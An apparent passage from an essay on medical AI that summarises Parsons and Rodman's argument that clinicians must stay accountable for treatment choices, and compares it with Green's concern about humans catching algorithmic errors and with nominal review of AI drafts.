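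In a 2026 commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue that a clinician should remain accountable. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises their argument. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnoses. But choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should take, which often has no single correct answer. Good care may require departing from the guidelines, and they believe someone must answer for that choice.

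They also argue that a doctor who will have to answer for the result, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. This is plausible, but the mock trials suggest that accountability can also push a doctor towards whatever is easiest to defend. In the Chinese trial in the last section, where physicians faced no real liability, telling them that they had full responsibility barely helped.

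Green is mainly concerned with whether people can catch an algorithm's errors, and Parsons and Rodman with who should make choices that accuracy can't settle. Both could be right about the same patient. An AI might diagnose her cancer better than any doctor, but she would still have to choose between a longer life and fewer side effects. Parsons and Rodman also say accountability is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision", a condition many review arrangements would fail. A doctor who approves hundreds of AI drafts a day without time to read them would not meet it, but could still be sued for the result.
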